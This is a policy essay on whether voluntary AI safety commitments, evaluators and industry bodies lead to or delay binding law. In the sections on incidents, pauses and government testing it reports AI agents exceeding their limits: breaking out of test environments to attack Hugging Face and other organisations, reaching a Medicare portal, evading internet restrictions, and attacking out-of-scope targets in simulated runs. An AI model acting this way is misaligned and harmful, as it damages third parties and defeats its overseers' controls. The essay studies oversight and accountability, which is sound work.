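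Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, seemed to make a much more demanding promise than publishing reports on time. According to the text quoted by PC Gamer, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's models advanced faster than its safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that pledge.

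Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. The first was that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one of its danger thresholds. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials would be better evidence, but more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish. The second was that the US federal government had not acted as the dangers became clear, as Anthropic had hoped governments would. The third was that a single company may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. The research organisation RAND considers its highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible", and thinks that reaching it will probably take help from national security agencies.

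Anthropic says it could have defined the later safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have gone against the policy's purpose. Instead, it separated the measures it will take whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Williams and Freund point out that the old pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could force a pause.

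Since its second version, the policy had included a footnote that allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic nevertheless gave the impression that its commitment was binding and did not correct people who took it that way. This may be the most serious criticism, because people could have planned around a conditional promise if they had known it was conditional.

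Version 3.0 did not lower any safeguard already in place. It also added Risk Reports, which Anthropic will publish every three to six months and which cover some models it uses only internally. Williams and Freund were rather negative at first and liked the policy more after reading it closely, but they still worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use it as an excuse. Mowshowitz took a similar view in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thought Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, but that breaking them officially now showed more integrity than breaking them silently later.

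Anthropic rewrote the pledge before it reached the levels at which the pledge would have mattered most, so nobody can know whether the company would have paused. It did keep an expensive promise in the same policy, which required stricter protections once a model might help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic activated those protections in May 2025. The company says the policy led it to build better filters than it otherwise would have, but it also says the costs were reasonable and that it could bear them alone.

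### How quickly incidents became known

A company can more easily hide an accident that only its own staff have noticed than a missing report. News of such accidents can take a long time to come out, as it did with the hacking incidents of 2026.

OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days and possibly more than a month later. Google confirmed in September, after a press report, that an incident had occurred during a test in May. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations dating back to April. It told the State Department in October about its model's visa applications, most of which dated from August.

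In the Medicare case, OpenAI already knew what had happened but had not yet told the government. The other delays are measured from the event itself, so they may include weeks in which the company had not noticed anything, and poor monitoring would explain them as well as secrecy would. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its own agents were probably responsible.

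The public learned of Anthropic's earliest breach and Google's incident after about the same delay, but Anthropic announced its breach, while Google confirmed a story that was already out. That difference counts in Anthropic's favour. It also suggests a problem with the whole comparison, which can only include incidents that somebody disclosed, so a company whose incidents stay secret has no measured delay.

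### Costly pauses

The best evidence that companies will sometimes give up an advantage for safety comes from the same months. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI took a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for deployment, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September an agent got past its internet restrictions during training, and OpenAI said it would pause most other work on its most capable models. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

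Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company went further on 30 November, putting off training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve their alignment and make their weights harder to steal. It may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

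*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the same decision as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The difference matters because a company that delays only the release already has the model and can keep using it internally, which it could not do if it had delayed training.

Six weeks is a real sacrifice in a close race, but investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic had been public for less than two weeks, and its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading proves little, but it fits Amodei's "Race to the Top" theory. Anthropic asks recruits to tell the employers they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Amodei writes that after a few such messages, the other companies become much more interested in that practice. He admits that the method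 works best for the leading company and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

The pauses are limited evidence that companies keep their voluntary promises. OpenAI paused after incidents that were already public or soon would be, while senators and regulators were watching, and it might have acted differently under less scrutiny. Anthropic delayed training in November, nine months after it had deleted its pledge to pause. Its written policy would not have predicted the delay, although in this case the company was more cautious than the policy required. A company that pauses at its own discretion also decides when to resume.

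Amodei wants a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic says it will try a wait of 14 days. That is better than nothing, and roughly what we would expect from a company acting alone, given the competitive game described earlier.

### Government testers and embedded evaluators

Voluntary access for government testers has improved after a poor start. At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before deployment. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of them had not yet given the British institute the agreed access by late April 2024. A year later, Google still shared a major model only after releasing it.

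OpenAI did much better in 2026, when it gave UK AISI a version of GPT-6 Astra before release with its filters against cyber misuse switched off. On 28 September the institute reported that the model had attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29% of simulated runs, compared with 6% for an earlier OpenAI model. A voluntary scheme had let a government body find and publish a result that was quite embarrassing for OpenAI, but the public didn't learn of it until more than three weeks after OpenAI had begun to release the model.

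Outsiders still learn little from this kind of testing about what happens inside a company between launches. On 12 September Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic with access like that of employees, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. This pledge could help more than any other recent one with the promises that nobody can check, because an evaluator inside the company can see whether its claim to have tested a model properly is true.

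Anthropic announced on 15 October, about five weeks after the pledge, that a team from METR had started work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They may publish their findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture details, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

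METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting, describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level get less information than METR but may also publish without approval. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

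OpenAI was slower. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in October it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors and would announce details within weeks. It had just dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them over how they had communicated with third-party evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties. An embedded evaluator will learn much less if employees are afraid to talk to them. Anthropic, by contrast, has encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues.

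Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI made only the looser promise in the Joint Commitment, to work with an external auditor or evaluator. They have until 31 December 2026 to hire one, so they were not yet late in early December.

### Which promises companies keep

One might expect companies to keep promises that are easy to keep, visible to outsiders, and shared by their rivals. The scores Wang and colleagues gave for the 2023 commitments are a reasonable test of this.

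| Promise to the White House | Public evidence by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | All 16 companies |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | Average score of 84% among the 8 companies that make such models |
| Share information with other companies | 9 of 16 companies |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Average score of 34% |
| Protect model weights | Average score of 17% |
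| Share non-public information with the government | 2 of 16 companies |

Visibility seems to matter a lot to whether companies keep their promises, but the study counted only public evidence, so it could hardly have found otherwise. Every company reported what its models can do, and these reports also serve as advertising. The overdue documents of 2025 are better evidence that visibility matters because they don't depend on the scoring method. Google added detail to its model card within weeks of public criticism, and named its testers on the day the parliamentarians' letter came out.

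Companies also did better where they had made arrangements with rivals. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Six of the eight companies that make audio or images sit on the steering committee of the same standards group for labelling such content. But the forum's members are also among the largest AI developers, with more staff to write reports, so membership may not explain the gap.

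How easy a promise is to keep explains less than one might think about whether companies keep it. A reward for people who find flaws costs a large company very little, yet half of the signatories showed no sign of offering one. A safety framework is mostly a document, yet eight Seoul signatories never produced theirs. Anthropic, however, kept its promise on embedded evaluators, even though this gave outsiders a close look at its secrets. Being easy to keep evidently does not help a promise much if nobody whose opinion matters to the company will notice the failure. Being very hard to keep does seem to matter, since the one promise that could have stopped a leading developer from training its next model was dropped before the company had to act on it.

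The most reliable promise about evaluation is therefore that a leading developer will publish something about the tests on a model it sells, though perhaps a few weeks late. A promise to test a model thoroughly before using it internally is much less reliable. Such testing could delay the company's own research, rivals could not see whether it had happened, and most developers have not yet given outsiders the access they would need to check.

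## Whether voluntary schemes lead to law or delay it

Hassabis and his supporters can accept most of this record, because they defend voluntary testing only as a first step. Their defence depends on law following, and the voluntary scheme itself may make that more or less likely.

### How a scheme can prepare for a law

If Congress required every frontier model to pass a test for help with biological weapons, somebody would have to write the test, choose the pass mark and find people able to run it. If a voluntary body had already been doing this work for two years, Congress could refer to that body's standard in a short statute, and a new agency could hire its staff. Otherwise the agency would start from nothing, probably with a legal deadline already running.

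A voluntary scheme can also change what companies want from Congress. A developer that already tests its models properly bears a burden that careless rivals avoid, so it loses little from a law that makes everyone test, and may gain a lot. In the invented two-developer game, a company gets 6 if it tests alone and 10 if a law makes its rival test too. Companies that keep their promises therefore have a selfish reason to lobby for a law, though they would prefer one that requires nothing beyond what they already do.

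Legislators often act after an accident, and then they act fast. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's servers. Two days later, according to MINT Research, House members introduced two rival bills, and the sponsors of both cited the incident. One of them, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security restrict or shut down a system after certain dangerous incidents. But it excludes incidents during structured testing, so the attack on Hugging Face would not necessarily have triggered it. The sponsors may have had good reasons for the exclusion, but a body with a few years of incident reports could help them get such details right. A voluntary scheme can have a standard ready for when legislators act, though it can't create the political opportunity for a law.

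### How companies can forestall a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, explain why companies might regulate themselves to avoid a law. Economists call this preemption, although in American law the word means a federal law overriding state laws.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that campaigners could win a law that sets the strictness of testing at 10. Each unit of strictness is worth 1 to them, and the campaign would take money and effort worth 4, so winning would leave them with a net gain of 6. If the companies volunteer a strictness of 6 before the campaign starts, the campaigners already have that 6 without campaigning. A campaign would gain them nothing more, and the companies avoid the last four units of strictness.

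The companies offer this much only because the threat is credible. If the campaign would cost 9, an offer of 1 is enough to prevent it, and if it would cost 10 or more, the companies need not offer anything. A campaign that might fail is also a weaker threat. Suppose it costs 4 but would succeed only half the time, and the companies would keep up their voluntary measures if it failed. An offer of 2 is then enough, because the campaigners would have an even chance of 10 or 2, which averages 6, or 2 after subtracting the cost of the campaign. Talk of a law may therefore be the reason for a generous voluntary offer, so the offer does not mean that legislators can safely stop talking about one.

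Maxwell and his co-authors found some support for this in data on toxic chemical releases. A greater threat of regulation, which they measured by membership of conservation groups, led firms to release less.

Forestalling a law can still be good for society. In the example, the campaigners end up with 6 with or without the law. If each unit of strictness costs the companies 0.5, they save 2 by complying with six units instead of ten. Nobody described so far is worse off, and Maxwell and colleagues work out conditions under which everyone gains once the cost of influencing policy is counted.

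But the example leaves out people who benefit from strict testing and never campaign for it. If each unit of strictness is worth 2 to these bystanders, they lose 8 when strictness falls from 10 to 6, far more than the companies save. With these numbers, the voluntary deal is better for society only if a unit of strictness costs the companies more than it is worth to the bystanders. That is quite possible if the last four units would be paperwork that protects nobody, but hard to believe if they would reduce the chance of a pandemic, since almost everyone would be a bystander.

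The deal may also not last. Once the companies have volunteered an effort of 6, the campaigners may let their staff go and lose press attention. If restarting the campaign would then cost them 7, the companies can cut their effort to 3 without provoking a new one.

### Whether voluntary action satisfies people

The campaigners in the model weigh gains against costs, but real people may simply feel that somebody is dealing with the problem. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, looked for this effect in environmental policy. Their experiments tested how voters, government officials and activists reached with help from the conservation society Audubon responded when companies adopted voluntary programmes. According to *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, the work covered six environmental issues.

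Malhotra and colleagues found that relatively modest voluntary programmes made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation. The effects were strongest when every company in an industry had joined. The results for activists and officials are probably more worrying than those for voters, because a law usually needs somebody to campaign for it and somebody to draft it.

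This last finding implies a trade-off for anyone designing a voluntary scheme for AI. A scheme that every frontier developer joins would do more good than one that leaves some out, but it would also make people more likely to think they don't need a law. SAFA, the planned industry body, might reduce demand for a law less if Meta stays outside it.

The results may not carry over to AI. People in an experiment think about the issue for a few minutes, whereas in a real political fight opponents of the industry would tell them that the voluntary programme is a sham. In two experiments on other subjects, announced changes to corporate practice sometimes had the opposite effect and increased public support for a law requiring the same thing, depending on people's political leanings. One explanation, which seems quite plausible for AI, is that the announcement alerts people to a problem they had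 not thought about. When six technology companies promise at the White House that their models will not hack into other people's systems, some voters will feel reassured and others will wonder why the companies needed to promise that.

The politics of 2026 do not suggest that voluntary pledges calmed the public. The companies signed the Joint Commitment in September. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in a November NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice of candidate. But the poll covered data centres as well as AI, and the year's hacking incidents would have raised concern anyway. We can't tell whether voters would have cared even more without the pledges.

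### How much delay is too much

A voluntary scheme that makes a law less likely may still be worth having if it reduces the risk enough in the meantime. The following numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 10% if nothing is done, 9% with a voluntary scheme and 5% with a law. Without the scheme, the law has a 40% chance of passing, so the expected risk is 40% of 5 plus 60% of 10, which is 8%. With the scheme, if the law has a chance *p* of passing, the expected risk is 5*p* + 9(1 − *p*), or 9 − 4*p*. This is below 8% only if *p* is above 25%. So the scheme still lowers the expected risk if it reduces the chance of a law from 40% to 30%, but raises the risk if it reduces that chance to 20%.

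The chance that the law had to begin with makes a large difference.

| Chance of a law without the scheme | Chance that must remain with the scheme |
|---|---|
| 20% | Above 0% |
| 40% | Above 25% |
| 60% | Above 50% |
| 80% | Above 75% |

A voluntary scheme does little harm by delaying a law that is unlikely to pass anyway, but when a law is close, even a small loss of momentum can outweigh the scheme's benefits. Two people could therefore agree on everything about a scheme, including how well it works, and still disagree about whether to support it because one of them thinks Congress was about to act. In July 2026, when the administration opposed licensing, a supporter of Hassabis's plan could fairly say that backing it put little at risk. That was harder to say in December, after an election in which AI had mattered to voters.

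A better scheme that reduced the risk to 7% would be worth having even if no law ever followed, because the expected risk without it is 8%. The original scheme could also improve the law. If Congress learned enough from the voluntary stage to reduce the risk under the law from 5% to 4%, the scheme would do harm only if it lowered the chance of a law below 20%. That threshold is only slightly lower than before, so what Congress might learn does not justify a scheme that makes a law much less likely.

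The discussion so far has assumed that a law either passes or doesn't, but it may also pass later. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models regulation, self-regulation and boycotts as events that unfold over time. When there is an active regulator, a firm in the model regulates itself to preempt public rules. According to the paper's summary, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays.

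A voluntary scheme that reduces risk can still do harm overall if it delays a law that would reduce risk more. Suppose the law is certain to pass eventually, and the risk is 1% a year with neither, 0.9% with the scheme and 0.5% with the law. If the law would arrive in three years without the scheme, the wait adds about 1.5 percentage points of risk compared with having the law at once. With the scheme, each year of waiting adds only 0.4 points, so it would take three years and nine months to add as much. The scheme therefore increases total risk if it delays the law by more than nine months, which is a short time for a Congress that can take years to pass a bill.

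Bengio's demand for a roadmap makes sense because a firm date for the compulsory stage would limit the delay and make it harder for legislators to lose interest without anyone noticing.

### What happened to the company frameworks

The best evidence for the first-step view comes from the safety frameworks that companies began to publish in 2023. Anthropic issued its policy that September, and two years later California passed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a framework. New York's RAISE Act has a similar requirement. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, are also expected to write a framework.

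Legislators might have invented something like this anyway, but it must have helped that leading companies were already doing it and could hardly call it impossible. The laws also largely kept the form of the voluntary documents, including each company's freedom to set its own danger thresholds. Copying industry practice gets a law passed sooner, but the law may demand little more than the industry had already agreed to.

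The same idea failed in Utah. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes HB 286, a bill by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia that would have made the largest developers publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee passed it unanimously. The White House then told the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which did not pass the Senate.

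Fiefia's bill was one of several targets. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed in December 2025, directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act could be partly void because it conflicted with federal rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures was a statute. EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the president nor the FTC can override state laws alone.

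The pressure may have had an effect without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its law in May, while suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI were still undecided. According to EPIC, the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements. The original law mainly concerned uses such as hiring and lending, so the change offers little evidence about frontier testing. But xAI signed the Joint Commitment four months later, which suggests that a company can fight binding rules and sign voluntary ones in the same year with little harm to its reputation.

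None of this fits the preemption model well. In that model, companies offer something good enough to make people stop asking for a law. There is no sign that anyone in Utah had stopped asking, and the White House opposed the bill.

### Cooperation under threat

The summer of 2026 is a better test of the idea that companies volunteer more when the government threatens them. In early May the New York Times reported that the administration was considering an executive order on government vetting of new models before release. Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that the review would not necessarily lead the government to block a model. A day after the report, CAISI announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The report didn't cause the agreements, since they can't have been negotiated overnight, but the companies may well have heard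 what the White House was discussing.

Trump's order, number 14409, followed in June under the title "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Faegre Drinker, *AI Briefing*, 2026). Besides the framework for voluntary access up to 30 days before release, it led to Gold Eagle, a Treasury-run clearinghouse that helps the government and companies find and repair software flaws, partly with frontier models such as Anthropic's Mythos.

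Hatheway had objected in advance that reviewing a model "without consequence" would not be meaningful oversight. She was also uneasy about depending on the companies' judgement. Anthropic had recently held back a Mythos model because of its hacking abilities, which she took as a reminder that a few executives were making decisions for the public.

The government then imposed a consequence that the order did not provide for. That month it placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it lifted them only after the company added safeguards (Axios, 2026). By mid-July OpenAI had also delayed the broad release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, while officials carried out security reviews. OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but a company will think hard before refusing a government that has just taken two of a rival's models off the market.

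These events support the preemption model's claim that threats make companies cooperate. Companies gave up weeks of sales, considerably more than most voluntary schemes had got from them. The events give less support to the claim that companies cooperate to avoid a law. The immediate threat came from officials who could act overnight and had published no standard, and this made the companies more interested in written rules. Hassabis, who took the treatment of Anthropic as a warning, published his plan a month later.

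Some legislators reached the same conclusion. In announcing the AI Kill Switch Act, Representative Ted Lieu complained that Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's models, MINT Research reports. So an improvised threat may do more than a successful voluntary scheme to persuade companies and politicians that they need a statute. Relying on such threats is risky, though, because officials who can punish companies without a standard can also use that power to favour some of them.

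### The FRONTIER Act and the states

The other bill of 23 July, the FRONTIER Act, is the closest Congress has come to a second step that leading developers might accept. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, make the Commerce Department the main overseer and require outside evaluators. OpenAI backs it, and Trahan's office quoted nine organisations praising it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, was not among them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

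The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. According to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026), the draft would have written existing federal programmes into law, much as the first-step view would predict, but it would also have blocked state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. Fiefia, one of the signatories, was still objecting to a three-year freeze at a panel in December, where he said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI," according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

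The FRONTIER Act as introduced would override less state law. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws, protect minors, make rules for businesses that use AI and decide what their own agencies buy. But risk transparency, audits and incident reporting are the core of Utah's failed bill and of what most states would want to require of a frontier developer.

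Federal preemption of this kind matters to the first-step argument because a weak statute can forestall a strong one, just as a voluntary scheme can. If Congress required modest audits and barred states from requiring more, campaigners could no longer seek stronger rules in the legislatures where they have had the most success, and companies would have one less reason to offer more than the federal minimum. OpenAI's June blueprint poses a similar risk because it would replace state rules with a federal evaluation that might not be ready.

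The case for a single national rule has some merit. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, though Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argues that inconsistent rules are especially costly for small businesses. That is a poor reason for this particular bill, because hardly any small businesses train models above 10^26 operations, and a company that does can afford to work out what several state laws require.

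On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would make Section 9(b) a floor, so that state laws that protect people more than the federal one would survive and weaker ones would be preempted. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement. These requirements would cover work inside the company, which Hassabis's plan mostly leaves out.

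A federal floor lets states keep up the pressure, but courts may have to decide which law is more protective. A state might require incident reports within two days but no audit, while the federal law requires an audit but allows two weeks for reports. A court could consider the reporting rule separately and let it stand, or compare the laws as a whole and strike it down. Alan Butler, the head of EPIC, suggests that Congress avoid much of this problem by writing a federal law that matches the strongest state protections and leaving courts to resolve direct conflicts in the usual way.

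By early December 2026 the FRONTIER Act was still a bill. Trahan had not released the full text of her new version, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she was considering going ahead without him. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse in early January, so she would have to reintroduce it.

The new House will have a Democratic majority of at least 259 to 173, which makes a floor more likely than a freeze. In the Senate, Democrats will hold 56 seats, four short of the 60 that most bills need to get past a filibuster. Neither majority is large enough to override a veto from the president, who asked Congress in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Some Republicans will have to agree before the companies are legally required to undergo testing, so the bill would probably be harder to pass without Obernolte.

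## Whether a body funded by the companies can judge them

A law that requires outside evaluation will achieve little if the evaluators depend on money they could lose by reporting bad results. SAFA, the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google plan to fund, would have the same problem. But several other industries pay for their own inspection, and some of it works fairly well, so industry funding alone does not make a body unfit to judge the companies.

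### How a company can influence its evaluator

Under the Joint Commitment, each company chooses its own auditor. That can bias the results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose three auditors would fail 10%, 30% and 50% of the same models because they disagree about how much evidence of safety is enough. A company that wants to launch on time has a reason to hire the most lenient one. If its rivals do the same, the stricter auditors lose their customers, and the industry ends up with the most lenient standard.

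Payment creates more pressure once the work has begun, because an evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer will have next year's contract in mind while it writes this year's report. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point to the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from it in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, draw a comparison with credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

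An evaluator that refuses payment still depends on companies for access to their models. Nguyen and colleagues wrote in July that companies granted access at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time. A developer that dislikes a report can delay sharing its next model without giving a reason. The delay would soon hurt an evaluator that has built its reputation on testing the newest systems.

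The developer may also control what the public sees. METR can publish its findings about Anthropic without permission, but SecureBio cannot. When a company must approve each publication, readers cannot tell whether the evaluator found nothing wrong or found something the company wanted to keep private.

Finally, most people who can test a frontier model could also get a job building one. Koivula and Tlaie warn that some assessors will own shares in a former employer that they cannot yet sell, and that others may later work for a company they assessed. Excluding all such people would be a mistake. CAISI has already lost one director because he had once worked for Anthropic, according to Kahn. It is more practical to make evaluators sell their shares and wait a year or two before they join a company they have judged.

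### The auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own inspectors comes from Gujarat, India, where certain polluting factories had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system.

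Under the new system, a factory no longer chose its auditor. The researchers assigned one at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers later repeated some of the readings, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot in the chimney gases), but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied.

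The factories also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. That is modest compared with the usual differences between factories, but the heaviest polluters, who had the most to fear from the regulator, made the largest cuts. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully when the factory was not paying them, so the false readings did not come only from a few dishonest firms.

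The experiment changed the choice of auditor, the payment and the re-checking together, so researchers cannot tell from it how much each change contributed. Its results were also easier to check than those of an AI evaluation, because an engineer can put a probe back in the same chimney and the reading has a right answer. Nobody has an equally firm answer to how much a model would help someone make a weapon. A second team could still repeat part of an AI evaluation to check the result, if the developer has kept the exact version of the model that the first team tested.

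### Chemical plants and nuclear plants

Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could punish a factory, but the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had no such enforcer. The industry's American trade association launched the programme five years after a 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It required members to follow codes of conduct on safety and pollution. Government agencies still enforced the ordinary law, but for the programme's first decade nobody outside a company had to verify that it followed the codes, and a company that ignored them faced no formal penalty.

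King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used government records of toxic emissions to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other chemical companies. Members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox suspect opportunism, since a company could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it required. Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in other ways that slowed their improvement. But the study does not support the expectation that a code of conduct will work without penalties.

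The programme seems to have done better on accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership reduced them. That makes sense, because an explosion destroys the owner's plant, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. AI developers may likewise accept their industry body's help in preventing accidents that would embarrass them, but do less about risks that fall mainly on outsiders.

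The nuclear industry has the most impressive record of self-policing. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the American utilities that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. INPO sends teams to inspect each plant roughly every two years. The teams include engineers on loan from other plants, who know what to look for. INPO grades each plant, and the utilities' chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the next two decades, but the government also tightened its own rules in that period, so the decline was not entirely due to INPO.

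Utilities had strong reasons to care about the safety of one another's plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard account of INPO, Joseph Rees explains that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. A poor INPO grade can also raise a plant's insurance premium, and the federal Price-Anderson Act requires all reactor owners to help pay for a major accident at any reactor. An owner could owe more than $150 million for each reactor it runs.

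Even this was not always enough. INPO criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting them to change. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a damning letter to the company's board, and senior executives left. INPO's criticism had an effect only after a regulator used its power to close the plant.

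AI developers could copy only part of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) model. The utilities mostly served separate regions and did not compete, so one could lend its engineers to another without giving away anything valuable. An Anthropic engineer who spent two weeks inspecting OpenAI would learn a great deal that OpenAI wants to keep secret. INPO also keeps its reports confidential, which encourages plant staff to speak openly but leaves the public unable to check the grades.

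Shared liability would be easier to transfer from nuclear power to AI. If every frontier developer had to help pay for a catastrophe that any one of them caused, each would have a reason to want strict inspection of its rivals. There would also be more money for victims than a single bankrupt company could provide. Congress would have to impose this duty by law, and careful developers would object to insuring reckless ones. Nuclear utilities could have made the same objection, and their liability for one another's accidents gave them a good reason to support INPO.

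### FINRA's structure

American brokers generally cannot opt out of FINRA, whereas a developer could opt out of the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan. FINRA explains that the Securities Exchange Act generally requires registered brokers to join a national securities association, and the SEC (2023) notes that FINRA is the only one. Brokers that trade only on exchanges they belong to are exempt, and in 2023 the SEC narrowed a further exemption. FINRA (2023) told Congress that lawmakers in the 1930s deliberately chose to build on the industry's existing self-regulation instead of relying on a federal agency alone.

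The SEC's supervision of FINRA is fairly thorough on paper. According to *Securities Regulation* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, FINRA needs SEC approval for its rules. SEC staff inspect FINRA's operations, including how it handles conflicts of interest, and began 21 such inspections in fiscal years 2021 to 2023. They also review some of FINRA's examinations of brokers, for instance when the SEC has found a problem at a firm that FINRA had missed. These reviews are much like the re-checking in Gujarat.

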